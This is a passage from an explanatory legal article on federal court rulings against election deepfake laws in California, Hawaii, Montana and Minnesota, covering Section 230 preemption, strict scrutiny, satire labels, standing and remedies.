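Mendez answered that the harms mentioned in *Alvarez* were ones the law already recognized, such as invasion of privacy or the impersonation of a government officer, and that harm to "electoral integrity" was not among them. AB 2839 also differed from defamation law because it did not require proof that a fake had damaged anyone. He thought even an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might violate it if someone decided the estimate undermined confidence in the election result.

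The weakest part of his reasoning relies on the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which he cited for the rule that even deliberate lies about the government have constitutional protection. The government cannot sue for libel, but politicians can still win damages for knowing lies that harm their reputations. The rule therefore does little to protect a malicious fake of a named candidate, which was AB 2839's main target.

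Judge Mendez classed AB 2839 as content-based and applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought the state could protect it through rebuttal and existing legal claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but said a sufficiently narrow labeling rule might survive.

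Mendez left in place only the spoken notice for sound recordings, which neither side had specifically discussed. California courts can sever an invalid part of a statute if what remains is complete and makes sense alone. Mendez found that brief notices at the start and end and at two-minute intervals were reasonable on their face, under a test that the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, uses for disclosures in political advertising. The provision seems to have had little use alone, because it set a condition for escaping a ban that the state could no longer enforce.

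California did not appeal, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The state also agreed not to enforce AB 2655 while the case continued, and the court extended that arrangement twice.

### August 5, 2025: Section 230 displaces AB 2655

Lawmakers knew AB 2655 might conflict with Section 230. The original bill said it would not alter any platform's rights under the federal statute, but the legislature deleted that sentence in March 2024. The state senate's judiciary committee later said the bill would probably face a challenge on this ground.

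Mendez announced his decision from the bench at a hearing on August 5, 2025. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 bars a state-law claim if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the service as a publisher or speaker, and someone else supplied the content. X and Rumble are online services and their users supply the posts, so the dispute was over whether AB 2655 treated the two companies as publishers.

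According to X Corp.'s account of the ruling, Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is part of publishing, so a law that makes a platform liable for leaving one up treats the platform as the publisher. Mendez found that adding a label is similar to editing, because it changes how the post appears. The reporting system existed to support the duties to remove and label, so it failed with them.

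Mendez found that AB 2655's reporting system also conflicted with Section 230. Section 230 shields a service from liability for giving its users the technical means to block objectionable material, but AB 2655 would have let officials sue a platform because they thought its reporting tool was inadequate. Mendez concluded that no part of the law could survive separately.

To justify a permanent injunction, the judge also had to find that the platforms would suffer irreparable harm. He accepted that compliance would be nearly impossible, partly because at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. That number appears to be too high, because X Corp.'s own breakdown includes 539 county and city clerks, whom AB 2655 treats as election officials. Without them, the listed races have only about 330 candidates. The mistake should not affect the main holding, since a duty to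 remove a user's post conflicts with Section 230 regardless of the number of candidates.

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, dated August 20, 2025, bars the state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble. In it, Judge Mendez declined to decide "at this time" the companies' other claims, including those under the First Amendment. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, whose posts could be removed under AB 2655, had also challenged it. They agreed that he need not decide their constitutional claims either, and in return the state promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 covers. That promise ends if the Ninth Circuit sets the judgment aside.

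So no court has decided whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. Alliance Defending Freedom's case page, *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, says that a federal court ruled both laws "unconstitutional" on August 29, but that day's decision concerns only AB 2839. A preempted law is unconstitutional in one sense, because the Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law, but preemption is unrelated to free speech.

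### August 29, 2025: AB 2839 violates the First Amendment

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made its final ruling on AB 2839 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Judge Mendez first found that the law discriminated in three ways. It singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting. It punished fakes that might hurt a candidate or reduce confidence in an election, but not fakes that flattered a candidate or made the count look more reliable. It also favored some speakers, such as broadcasters and websites, by exempting them from damages.

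California again compared the law to those against defamation and fraud. It argued that lies meant to manipulate voters cause a harm that courts can recognize. Mendez replied that intent to deceive is not enough under *Alvarez*, and that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

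Mendez thought the most important difference from defamation was who could sue. A defamation plaintiff must be the person whose reputation suffered, while AB 2839 let any recipient sue. He feared people would use these lawsuits to silence opponents, and wrote that the law let almost anyone act as "a censorship czar".

#### The less restrictive means

Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to pass at least strict scrutiny. The state won the first half of that test. It cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that seemed to come from President Biden and told people not to vote, and its expert testified that deepfakes can change voters' behavior and make them doubt results. Mendez found the interest compelling. But California also had to show that milder measures would fail, and he named several that it had not ruled out:

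- The state could rely on existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement.
- It could limit the ban to false speech that actually interferes with voters, coerces them or intimidates them.
- It could limit the ban to demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote.
- It could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them.
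- It could leave correction to fact-checkers and other speakers, pay for public education about AI, or set up committees to combat deceptive election content.

The state's best reply came from its expert, who said that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to counteract them. The plaintiffs' expert said that fact-checking already works on a large scale through Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to posts, and through X's chatbot, Grok. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because California had the burden of proof and had offered no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

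The judge's confidence in rebuttal is questionable when a fake appears the night before an election. His 2024 order quoted Justice Brandeis's defense of answering falsehood with more speech, which begins with the condition "If there be time". But this objection would support a ban covering only the last few days before a vote. It does not explain why California needed one that began 120 days before, when a candidate has months to respond.

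The state also invoked *Moody*, arguing that a court should uphold the law if its valid applications outweighed the invalid ones. Mendez accepted that the law had some valid applications, since it covered defamatory and fraudulent fakes. But he reasoned that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application, relying on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. He added that the invalid applications would usually outnumber the valid ones anyway, but he made no detailed comparison. An appeals court might have questioned that omission, but the state did not appeal.

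#### The label that filled the screen

California argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear because the definition would not cover obvious satire, which does not look authentic, and satire that did look authentic would need only a label. Mendez rejected the first point because ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. The state had also said in 2024 that a voter who saw the Harris video "could have concluded" that it was real.

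AB 2839's label was supposed to protect satirists, but Judge Mendez found that it made many of their videos impossible. He wrote that a required disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". He compared the label, which could fill the entire screen, with San Francisco's health warning for sugary drinks, which the Ninth Circuit had found too burdensome at 20 percent of an advertisement.

The state argued that the label was a disclosure like those in campaign finance law, which courts review less strictly. Mendez replied that satirists make creative work, and that a rule compelling noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny even if its only aim is transparency. This was a stricter position than he took in 2024, when he said a narrow label might survive.

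The state also offered to drop the text-size rule and keep a smaller label. But with the ban gone, humorists would have had to label their work while people who made fakes to deceive would not. The judge now rejected the spoken notice as well, because it applied only to candidates who posted fakes of themselves, so no part of AB 2839 survived.

#### Vagueness

Mendez did not need to decide in 2024 whether the law was too vague. In 2025 he held that it was, because nobody can reliably say what harms a candidate's "electoral prospects". He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might excite the candidate's supporters and repel other voters, so whether it breaks the law would depend on who saw it.

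At the hearing, Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video. The lawyer would not take a position, although Newsom had said eleven months earlier that he had made the video illegal. Mendez reasoned that if the state could not tell whether its law applied to the best-known video in the case, speakers could not be expected to know either.

The injunction is narrower than the opinion. It prevents only the attorney general, the secretary of state and people acting with them from enforcing AB 2839, and only against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2024 order was not expressly limited to particular plaintiffs. Mendez did not explain the change, but the Supreme Court had decided *CASA* two months earlier. The order also does not stop private viewers from suing other satirists under AB 2839.

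### The appeal over AB 2655

Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, in case No. 25-6138. Ballotpedia lists it as an appeal of the AB 2839 ruling, but Alliance Defending Freedom says that California did not appeal that ruling, and the questions before the Ninth Circuit concern only AB 2655.

The state makes three main arguments that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, as its opponents' briefs quote them:

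- A publisher chooses what to carry. AB 2655 gives a platform no choice about a deepfake that meets the definition, so it does not regulate publishing decisions.
- The law does not make platforms search for deepfakes. They have to act only after someone reports one.
- A platform that breaks the law becomes liable for disobeying a statute and not for making an editorial choice.

The first argument seems the weakest, because if a state could avoid Section 230 by leaving platforms no choice, the strictest laws would be the safest from challenge. X Corp. similarly objects to the third argument because every law creates a duty to obey it. The Ninth Circuit has already applied Section 230 to claims based on statutes.

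The second argument has more support, because the Ninth Circuit has considered in some decisions whether a law would force a service to monitor what users post. But in a 2025 case involving Twitter (now X), the court also treated removing a post after learning about it as publishing. AB 2655's requirement to identify and remove copies makes the argument even harder to defend.

The state filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the plaintiffs answered on March 11. A week later several groups asked the court to affirm. FIRE and TechFreedom did so in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), and the Washington Legal Foundation describes its own brief in *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026). In August 2026 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute still listed the case as open, with the March briefs as the latest step.

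If the Ninth Circuit affirms the AB 2655 ruling on Section 230, it need not address free speech, though the plaintiffs have asked it to rule against the law on First Amendment grounds as well. If it reverses and sends the case back, Mendez would have to take up those claims, and the state's promise not to enforce the law would lapse. AB 2655 would be in a somewhat better position than AB 2839, because it exempts satire without requiring a label and does not let every viewer sue. But like AB 2839, it punishes only fakes that harm candidates or reduce confidence in elections, which Mendez has already called viewpoint discrimination. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the state has conceded that AB 2655 must pass strict scrutiny.

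### The third law

The plaintiffs did not challenge AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their own ads, and neither judgment affects it. Because it applies to organizations that pay for political advertising, it is closer to ordinary campaign finance disclosure than the label on satire was. Mendez's opinions offer support both for and against such a rule. In 2024 he accepted a short spoken notice under the test for political ads, but in 2025 he wrote that strict scrutiny would apply to the label on satire even if it resembled campaign finance disclosure.

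## Why did Hawaii's and Montana's election laws fail in court too?

Hawaii's Act 191 and Montana's SB 25 differ from California's AB 2839 in what they prohibit and who can sue, but federal judges ruled against both in 2026. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Act 191 on January 30, and Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction against SB 25 on September 16. Both judges accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the laws poorly tailored to it. They differed on viewpoint discrimination, and Park's order is much broader than Watters's.

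### What Act 191 prohibited

Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, signed Act 191 in July 2024, two months before California enacted AB 2839. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the act prohibited anyone from distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or change how people voted. The state did not have to prove that either had happened.

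The media had to show a person saying or doing something they had not, convincingly enough for a reasonable viewer to believe it. It also had to be an advertisement, but this did little to narrow the ban because the law defined an advertisement as any communication, paid or unpaid, that identified a candidate or ballot question, even by implication, and took a side. Bumper stickers and similar items were excluded.

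Hawaii's ban ran from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year until the general election, or about nine months. California's began 120 days before an election.

Hawaii's law allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text, as California also required. Anyone who altered an existing picture or recording also had to cite the original. The law had no exemption for satire. It did exempt broadcasters, unless they had helped make the fake, and online services, unless they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident.

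A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and intent to cause violence made it a felony. The person depicted, or any organization representing voters likely to be deceived, could sue for damages.

### Whether the satirists could sue

The Babylon Bee, a plaintiff in the California case, sued in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics to a few thousand followers. O'Brien wanted to publish AI-generated images of President Trump endorsing Green for reelection and of Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled". She would not add a disclaimer, so she planned not to publish them while the act was in force.

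Hawaii argued that neither plaintiff had standing because neither was going to break the law. It said that reasonable viewers do not believe satire and that the ban covered only plain appeals to vote for or against someone. Park replied that plaintiffs need only show that a law arguably covers what they want to say. Fact-checkers had reviewed Babylon Bee stories, and people had mistaken the stories for real news. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit had declined to read Hawaii's definition of advertisement as narrowly as the state wanted. At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that O'Brien's images could count as advertisements if viewed in isolation.

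The state also never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs, and Park treated its silence as a credible threat of prosecution. She added that such a promise would not have removed the danger, because candidates and voter organizations could also sue. To get an injunction, they had to show only that injury or deception was likely.

The evidence that some readers believed a joke is more useful for establishing standing than for deciding the merits, because a prosecutor would have had to prove that a reasonable viewer would believe it.

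### Content, speaker and viewpoint

Hawaii conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject and distinguished between speakers, and Park found that it discriminated on both grounds. The disclaimer did not help the state's case, because Park, like Mendez, treated it as compelled noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

The state had more success arguing that the act was neutral between opinions. Park found no viewpoint discrimination in the text, because a flattering fake can change votes as easily as a hostile one. But she predicted in a footnote that the act would work against critics in practice, since no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them.

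That prediction leaves out the candidate's opponent. A fake endorsement that helps Green hurts whoever is running against him, and Act 191 let any candidate who was likely to suffer injury ask a court to stop the ad. But the result did not depend on this footnote, because discrimination by content was enough to trigger strict scrutiny.

### The trouble with "risk"

Hawaii could have avoided strict scrutiny if Act 191 had covered only unprotected speech. Park compared the act with defamation and fraud laws, which usually require proof of actual harm, whereas Act 191 required only what she called a "speculative and unquantifiable 'risk' of harm".

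The second risk in the statute, changing how people vote, is especially broad because most political advertising aims to change votes. O'Brien openly accepted the risk that her posts would persuade people not to vote for Green. The statute therefore relied almost entirely on the requirement that a fake be believable to separate deception from ordinary persuasion.

Park also held that the same wording made the act unconstitutionally vague. Speakers had to estimate a risk before posting, with no objective standard. Officials then had to make their own estimate, which could reflect their opinion of the speaker. Park thought the recklessness requirement made the ban harder to understand, although the state had presented it as a protection for speakers.

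The laws would have avoided much of this criticism if they had required actual harm. But a state that must wait until a fake damages a candidate will often act too late to protect the election, even though it can punish the person responsible.

### What Hawaii could have done instead

Park accepted the state's interest based on expert evidence that deepfakes can weaken trust in news, confuse voters and lower turnout. She noted that nothing in the record supported the legislature's claim that deepfakes lead to election violence. The state then had to show that less restrictive measures would not work, and she considered three such measures.

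The plaintiffs suggested that Hawaii could correct false ads itself, or set up a database or committee to flag them. The state's expert answered, as California's had, that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert said the same was true of written falsehoods, and cited research in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. Park found rebuttal a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence".

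Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people about media and politics helps them recognize deepfakes. The state's expert objected only that teaching would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

Hawaii offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate. It already punishes people who knowingly publish false information about when, where or how to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal, and it has laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. When defending the scope of Act 191, the state had conceded that much of what the act restricted was defamation, and Park took this as a sign that defamation law could deal with it.

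Her finding on rebuttal is the easiest to question. She decided the case by summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available only if the parties have no genuine dispute over important facts. Judges are not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence at that stage. But both sides had told her there was no such dispute, and the state had the burden of proof. The findings on education and existing law are stronger, because the state's expert supported one and a concession by the state supported the other.

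### The *Moody* defense

Hawaii's broadest argument was that *Moody* required Park to compare all of the act's valid and invalid applications, and that the valid ones outweighed the invalid ones. Park was unsure whether she had to make this comparison. The Supreme Court has not required it for laws that discriminate by viewpoint, but the rule is less clear for laws that discriminate only by content and speaker. She made the comparison as a precaution.

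The state's lawyer damaged this defense at the hearing by conceding that Act 191 covered a private message that only one person saw. Park reasoned that the ban could therefore apply to a fake sent to someone who might not vote in Hawaii. The ban also applied to satire and commentary that identified a candidate only by implication. She concluded that the invalid applications would consistently outweigh the valid ones, such as defamation and fraud.

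She seems to have overstated the act's reach when she agreed with the plaintiffs that its reference to "digital technology" could cover any alteration of an image, however minor. The altered image also had to make a reasonable viewer believe that speech or conduct had occurred when it had not, so brightening a photograph would not have counted.

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the ruling an important victory for satiric commentary. The ruling also prevents the state from using Act 191 against deepfakes that are not satire, such as a fake confession meant to fool viewers.

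### Montana's narrower law

Montana's legislature held hearings on SB 25 in early 2025, a few months after Judge Mendez had blocked most of AB 2839. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) avoids several features that he had criticized:

- It exempts satire and parody without requiring a label.
- It covers people and groups "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor an election message. The act does not define that phrase, but someone who shares a meme for free is probably outside it.
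- Only a candidate, or a party representing one, can bring a private suit, and the evidence must be clear and convincing.
- The label on a video need fill only 4 percent of the picture's height. In print, 12-point bold type is enough.
- The restricted period starts 60 days before voting begins.

Within those limits, SB 25 applies to AI-generated or synthetic media that depicts a candidate or party and is meant either to damage their reputation or to "otherwise deceive a voter". The media must also either look real to a reasonable person or give a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original. A sponsor is liable if they "knew or should have known" that the message was a deepfake, so carelessly failing to recognize it as one is enough.

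The first violation that the state's Commissioner of Political Practices finds brings a civil penalty. The second goes to a prosecutor as a misdemeanor, and the third as a felony punishable by up to two years in prison.

In *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), called SB 25 "even more sweeping and punitive" than the laws in California and Hawaii. They are right about the felony penalty and the carelessness standard, but SB 25 covers fewer speakers than Hawaii's law and applies for a shorter time. They also wrote that candidates could collect up to $10,000 without showing actual damages, but the statute appears to allow that sum, as punitive damages, only to candidates who have proved actual damages.

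### Pronoun pins, pride flags and a gas pump

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, is the treasurer of a political committee called Accountability in State Government. Before the 2026 primary, the committee sent mailers that used altered photographs to criticize legislators' voting records. Two showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, as a comment on bills they had supported. A third showed a candidate who had voted to raise the gas tax holding a gas pump, with dollar bills pouring from the nozzle and a price of an "Arm" and a "Leg".

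Three candidates filed complaints with the commissioner, Chris Gallus, who wrote to the committee that he was investigating. Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, the state attorney general and a county attorney on May 6, 2026. In July they asked for an injunction so they could send similar mailers before the November election.

On August 20, the day before the hearing, Gallus told the court that the mailers were satire after all. He called the images "humorous or outlandish", said they "fall squarely" within definitions of satire, and announced that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute, which represents Bartel, accused the defendants of trying to avoid a ruling.

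Whatever the motive, the delay shows a weakness in the exemption for satire. SB 25 does not define satire, so a speaker doesn't find out whether the exemption applies until an official or a judge decides. Here the first complaint was dated April 20, and the decision took four months. Nobody would mistake the gas pump for a real event, but a candidate could well have carried a pride flag, and another commissioner might have decided differently about those mailers.

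### Judge Watters's order

The commissioner's concession did not end the case. Watters found that the plaintiffs had standing and that the promised dismissals did not make the dispute moot, AI Challenge Watch reports. According to Lutey, she thought the plaintiffs' fear of enforcement was legitimate because of the complaints during the primary and the commissioner's response to them. Gallus's promise also covered only the old mailers, and any candidate who disliked the next one could file a new complaint.

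Watters held that SB 25 restricts speech by both content and viewpoint, so she applied strict scrutiny. She found the state's interest in protecting elections compelling, although the plaintiffs had argued that the Supreme Court has accepted only the prevention of corruption as a reason to restrict campaign speech. They had also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, told a committee she had not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana. Watters ruled against the state because the law was not narrowly tailored.

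The Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to compelled political speech as well as to bans, so a law that only requires labels on political deepfakes faces the same test. Ellis has defended Montana's SB 25 by saying that it bans nothing and "just requires disclosure," as KTVQ reported in *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* similarly describes Hawaii's law as a disclaimer requirement. The description is fair for both laws, since a speaker in either state could publish almost any deepfake with the right label.

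Montana's label was much smaller than Hawaii's, so the plaintiffs focused on its wording. The required text states that the mailer "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Bartel feared that readers would apply those words to his claims about voting records, which he says are accurate. The plaintiffs also objected that the eight-second audio notice could take up more than half of a short radio ad. That is true of a 15-second ad, but the notice would take up about a quarter of a 30-second one.

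### Why it matters that SB 25 singled out attacks

MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes SB 25 as a law on negative political ads. The plaintiffs argued that the law allowed deepfakes of President Trump praying or playing professional football but banned one of him in a fascist's uniform.

SB 25 also covers media meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which can include flattering fakes, but it is stricter toward criticism than toward praise. Suppose a campaign invents a photograph of its candidate serving meals at a homeless shelter. SB 25 applies if the campaign wants voters to believe the picture. If an opponent invents a photograph of the same candidate walking past a homeless man, intent to injure the candidate's reputation is enough, even if the opponent did not mean to deceive anyone.

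This difference hurts the state in several ways. Some decisions treat viewpoint discrimination as enough to strike down a law, so a judge need not ask whether the law is narrowly tailored. The state also loses the argument that Hawaii based on *Moody*, as happened to California. Flattering fakes can mislead voters just as badly, so going easier on them makes little sense if the aim is to keep voters from being misled.

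Legislators also appear to have been protecting themselves. SB 25's preamble refers to "false, negative portrayals" that damage the reputation of an "officeholder, incumbent, or candidate". Monforton and Schulman quote a state representative who told a committee that the bill would let legislators defend their honor. A government has no legitimate interest in shielding its members from criticism.

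Montana could remove this defect by deleting the words about reputation and covering every fake meant to deceive voters, but the Hawaii case suggests that this would not be enough to save the law. The text of Hawaii's Act 191 treated praise and criticism alike, and the act still failed because it was content-based and the state had not ruled out milder measures.

### The two rulings compared

| Question | Hawaii, Act 191 | Montana, SB 25 |
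|---|---|---|
| Type of ruling | Final judgment | Preliminary injunction |
| Standing | Yes; officials had not ruled out enforcement | Yes; the promise to dismiss complaints did not end the dispute |
| Content-based | Yes, as the state conceded | Yes |
| Viewpoint discrimination | Not on its face, but likely in effect | Yes |
| Speaker discrimination | Yes | Argued by the plaintiffs; no ruling reported |
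| Compelling interest | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowly tailored | No | Probably not |
| Vagueness | Too vague | Argued by the plaintiffs; no ruling reported |
| Who is protected | Everyone, against enforcement by the officials sued | Bartel and his committee |

These rulings and the decision on AB 2839 are less independent of one another than they might seem. All three states are in the Ninth Circuit, so the judges worked from the same precedents, and Park repeatedly quoted Mendez. The lawyers overlapped too. Alliance Defending Freedom represented The Babylon Bee in both California and Hawaii, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes the Montana suit as the organization's third against an election deepfake law. A judge outside the Ninth Circuit could read the same Supreme Court cases differently.

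### Who is still bound by each law

Park ordered the officials to stop enforcing Act 191 and did not limit the order to the plaintiffs or discuss *CASA*. Watters applied *CASA* and gave relief only to Bartel and his committee. Another committee that mailed the same gas pump picture could still face a complaint, although it could cite her opinion and the commissioner's view that the image is satire.

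Even Bartel may not be fully protected, because SB 25 lets candidates sue on their own and an injunction against state officials does not normally bind people who were not part of the case. A candidate who sued him would still have to persuade another judge that the law is valid.

Hawaii settled its case in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's case page, *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, which lists no appeal.

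Montana's case is still open. In late September 2026, AI Challenge Watch listed no appeal, but the state had until mid-October to file one. If the state appealed, the Ninth Circuit could become the first appeals court to decide whether a state may require labels on election deepfakes. If it did not, the case continues before Watters, who has not yet made a final ruling on SB 25.

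## Why is Minnesota's election deepfake law still in force?

Minnesota has banned some election deepfakes since August 2023, and no court has decided whether the ban is constitutional. In the two lawsuits challenging it, federal judges relied on the plaintiffs' standing or delay and did not rule on free speech. Minnesota could therefore still enforce its law in the autumn of 2026, after judges had ruled against the election deepfake laws of California, Hawaii and Montana.

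### What section 609.771 bans

The ban is section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes. Under the version in force since July 2024, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant disseminated a deepfake or agreed to disseminate one;
- the item is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something a real individual said or did, and its production depended mainly on technology and not on a human impersonator;
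- the defendant knew it was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded the possibility;
- the person shown had not consented;
- the defendant intended to injure a candidate or influence an election result;
- the dissemination took place within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting had begun for a primary or general election.

The state does not have to show that the fake harmed anyone or was likely to. The intent requirement excludes few posts, since most people who post about a candidate hope to influence the election. The law has no exemption for satire or news and does not mention labels. It exempts only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's ad.

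A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender meant to cause violence, and to five years and $10,000 for a second conviction within five years. A convicted candidate for state or local office also loses the nomination or the office. Prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate the deepfake is likely to harm can ask a court to stop it, but they can't sue for damages under this statute.

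The original law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake, so carelessness was enough. In 2024 lawmakers raised that standard to recklessness, added loss of office as a penalty and changed the dates when the law applies.

Minnesota's ban used to start 90 days before an election, but lawmakers deleted that period in 2024, according to the amending text in AGORA's *Minnesota House Bill 4772*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The ban now starts with absentee voting, normally 46 days before an election, so it covers about half as much time before a general election as it once did. It now also applies before party conventions. News reports often still describe the 90-day period as current, and two courts treated the 2024 dates as additions to it.

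### Kohls and Franson

Christopher Kohls, who made the fake Harris ad at the center of the California case, sued Minnesota on September 27, 2024. His co-plaintiff was Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared the ad. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied their motion in the *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated January 10.

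Kohls lost because he had labeled his videos as parody. His title included the word "PARODY", and viewers saw a notice that the sound or visuals had been "significantly edited or digitally generated". Provinzino reasoned that the statute covers only fakes a reasonable person would believe, and that parody in the constitutional sense is speech nobody could reasonably take as fact. She concluded that the law did not apply to his videos, so he had no standing.

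Franson had reposted the same video from Elon Musk's account, where it carried no label. Minnesota argued that even without a label, the script was too implausible to fool anyone. Provinzino disagreed, because Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had both treated Musk's post as realistic, and the state's own expert had written that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. Because the law arguably covered Franson's post, she had standing. The local county attorney had declared that he did not currently intend to enforce the law against anyone, but the judge gave this no weight because the attorney could change his mind.

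Franson lost instead because she waited too long. She asked for an injunction more than 16 months after the governor signed the law on May 26, 2023. She had also voted for the law, and Provinzino called the harm partly self-inflicted. Franson replied that she had not understood how broad the law was until July 2024, when a colleague posted a reminder about it. Her lawyer also incorrectly said that Minnesota had held no elections in 2023.

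Courts in the region usually find irreparable harm when a free-speech plaintiff is likely to win. But in 2024 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, allowed a judge to refuse an injunction solely because the plaintiff had delayed in seeking it. Provinzino refused Franson's request on that ground, without assessing whether Franson was likely to win. She wrote that a decision on the constitutional claims "will eventually be made".

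#### The Eighth Circuit's decision

The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026, in an opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Kohls had argued that the law hurt him even if it did not cover his own posts, because other people would be afraid to share them and he would lose income. Colloton answered that users had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that Kohls had produced no evidence that fear had stopped anyone from sharing his posts.

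The court agreed that Franson's 16-month delay was too long. It undercut the "sense of urgency" that normally comes with such a request, according to the opinion, which is quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Franson argued that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendments. Colloton replied that the amendments changed only timing and penalties, and that her speech had been at risk of prosecution since 2023.

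He overlooked the change from carelessness to recklessness, but it narrowed the law and could not have helped Franson. The new penalty is a better argument for her. Before July 2024, a conviction under this section did not threaten a legislator's seat, and a legislator willing to risk a $1,000 fine for a joke might not be willing to risk her seat. But Franson had asked the court to block the whole ban, most of which was more than a year old.

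The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judges they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional questions. Colloton declined to give any. He pointed out that the plaintiffs had agreed to pause the case in the trial court during the appeal, and that it could otherwise have moved toward a final ruling that year.

In March the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents both plaintiffs, asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. It objected that the word "parody" was in the title and not in the video, and that the statute does not exempt a fake because of what accompanies it. This argument has some support, because the statute defines a deepfake by how realistic the item is, and a title can disappear when someone reposts a clip. The court's reading is also reasonable, because most viewers see a video together with its title, and that reading keeps a criminal law from reaching protected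 speech. The court denied the petition.

Although Kohls lost, the decision gives him some protection. A prosecutor who charged him over a labeled parody would have to explain why two federal courts had misread the statute. But Minnesota's own courts have the final word on what a state law means and could read it differently. The decision also doesn't protect someone who shares his video without the label.

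Under the ruling, a video with a clear parody label now appears to fall outside Minnesota's ban, which complicates the usual description of the law. The National Conference of State Legislatures lists Minnesota as one of three states that prohibit certain election deepfakes even with a warning, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Neither court decided whether a plain notice that AI made the video would also exempt it.

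### The expert who cited an invented article

To defend the law, Attorney General Keith Ellison filed declarations from two experts, who both concluded that answering deepfakes with more speech would not be enough. One expert, Professor Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that did not exist. Ellison's office admitted that the error came from Hancock's use of ChatGPT and asked permission to file the same declaration with corrected references. The plaintiffs objected that a witness who had missed invented sources could not have checked the rest carefully.

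Provinzino excluded the original declaration and did not consider the corrected one. She wrote that the attorney general had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

The exclusion did not affect the result. Provinzino noted that the experts' opinions concerned free speech and were largely irrelevant to a decision about delay. The exclusion could matter later, because Minnesota would need evidence that rebuttal would not work. California and Hawaii both lost after failing to prove this. Minnesota still has its second expert and can look for others.

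### X Corp.'s suit
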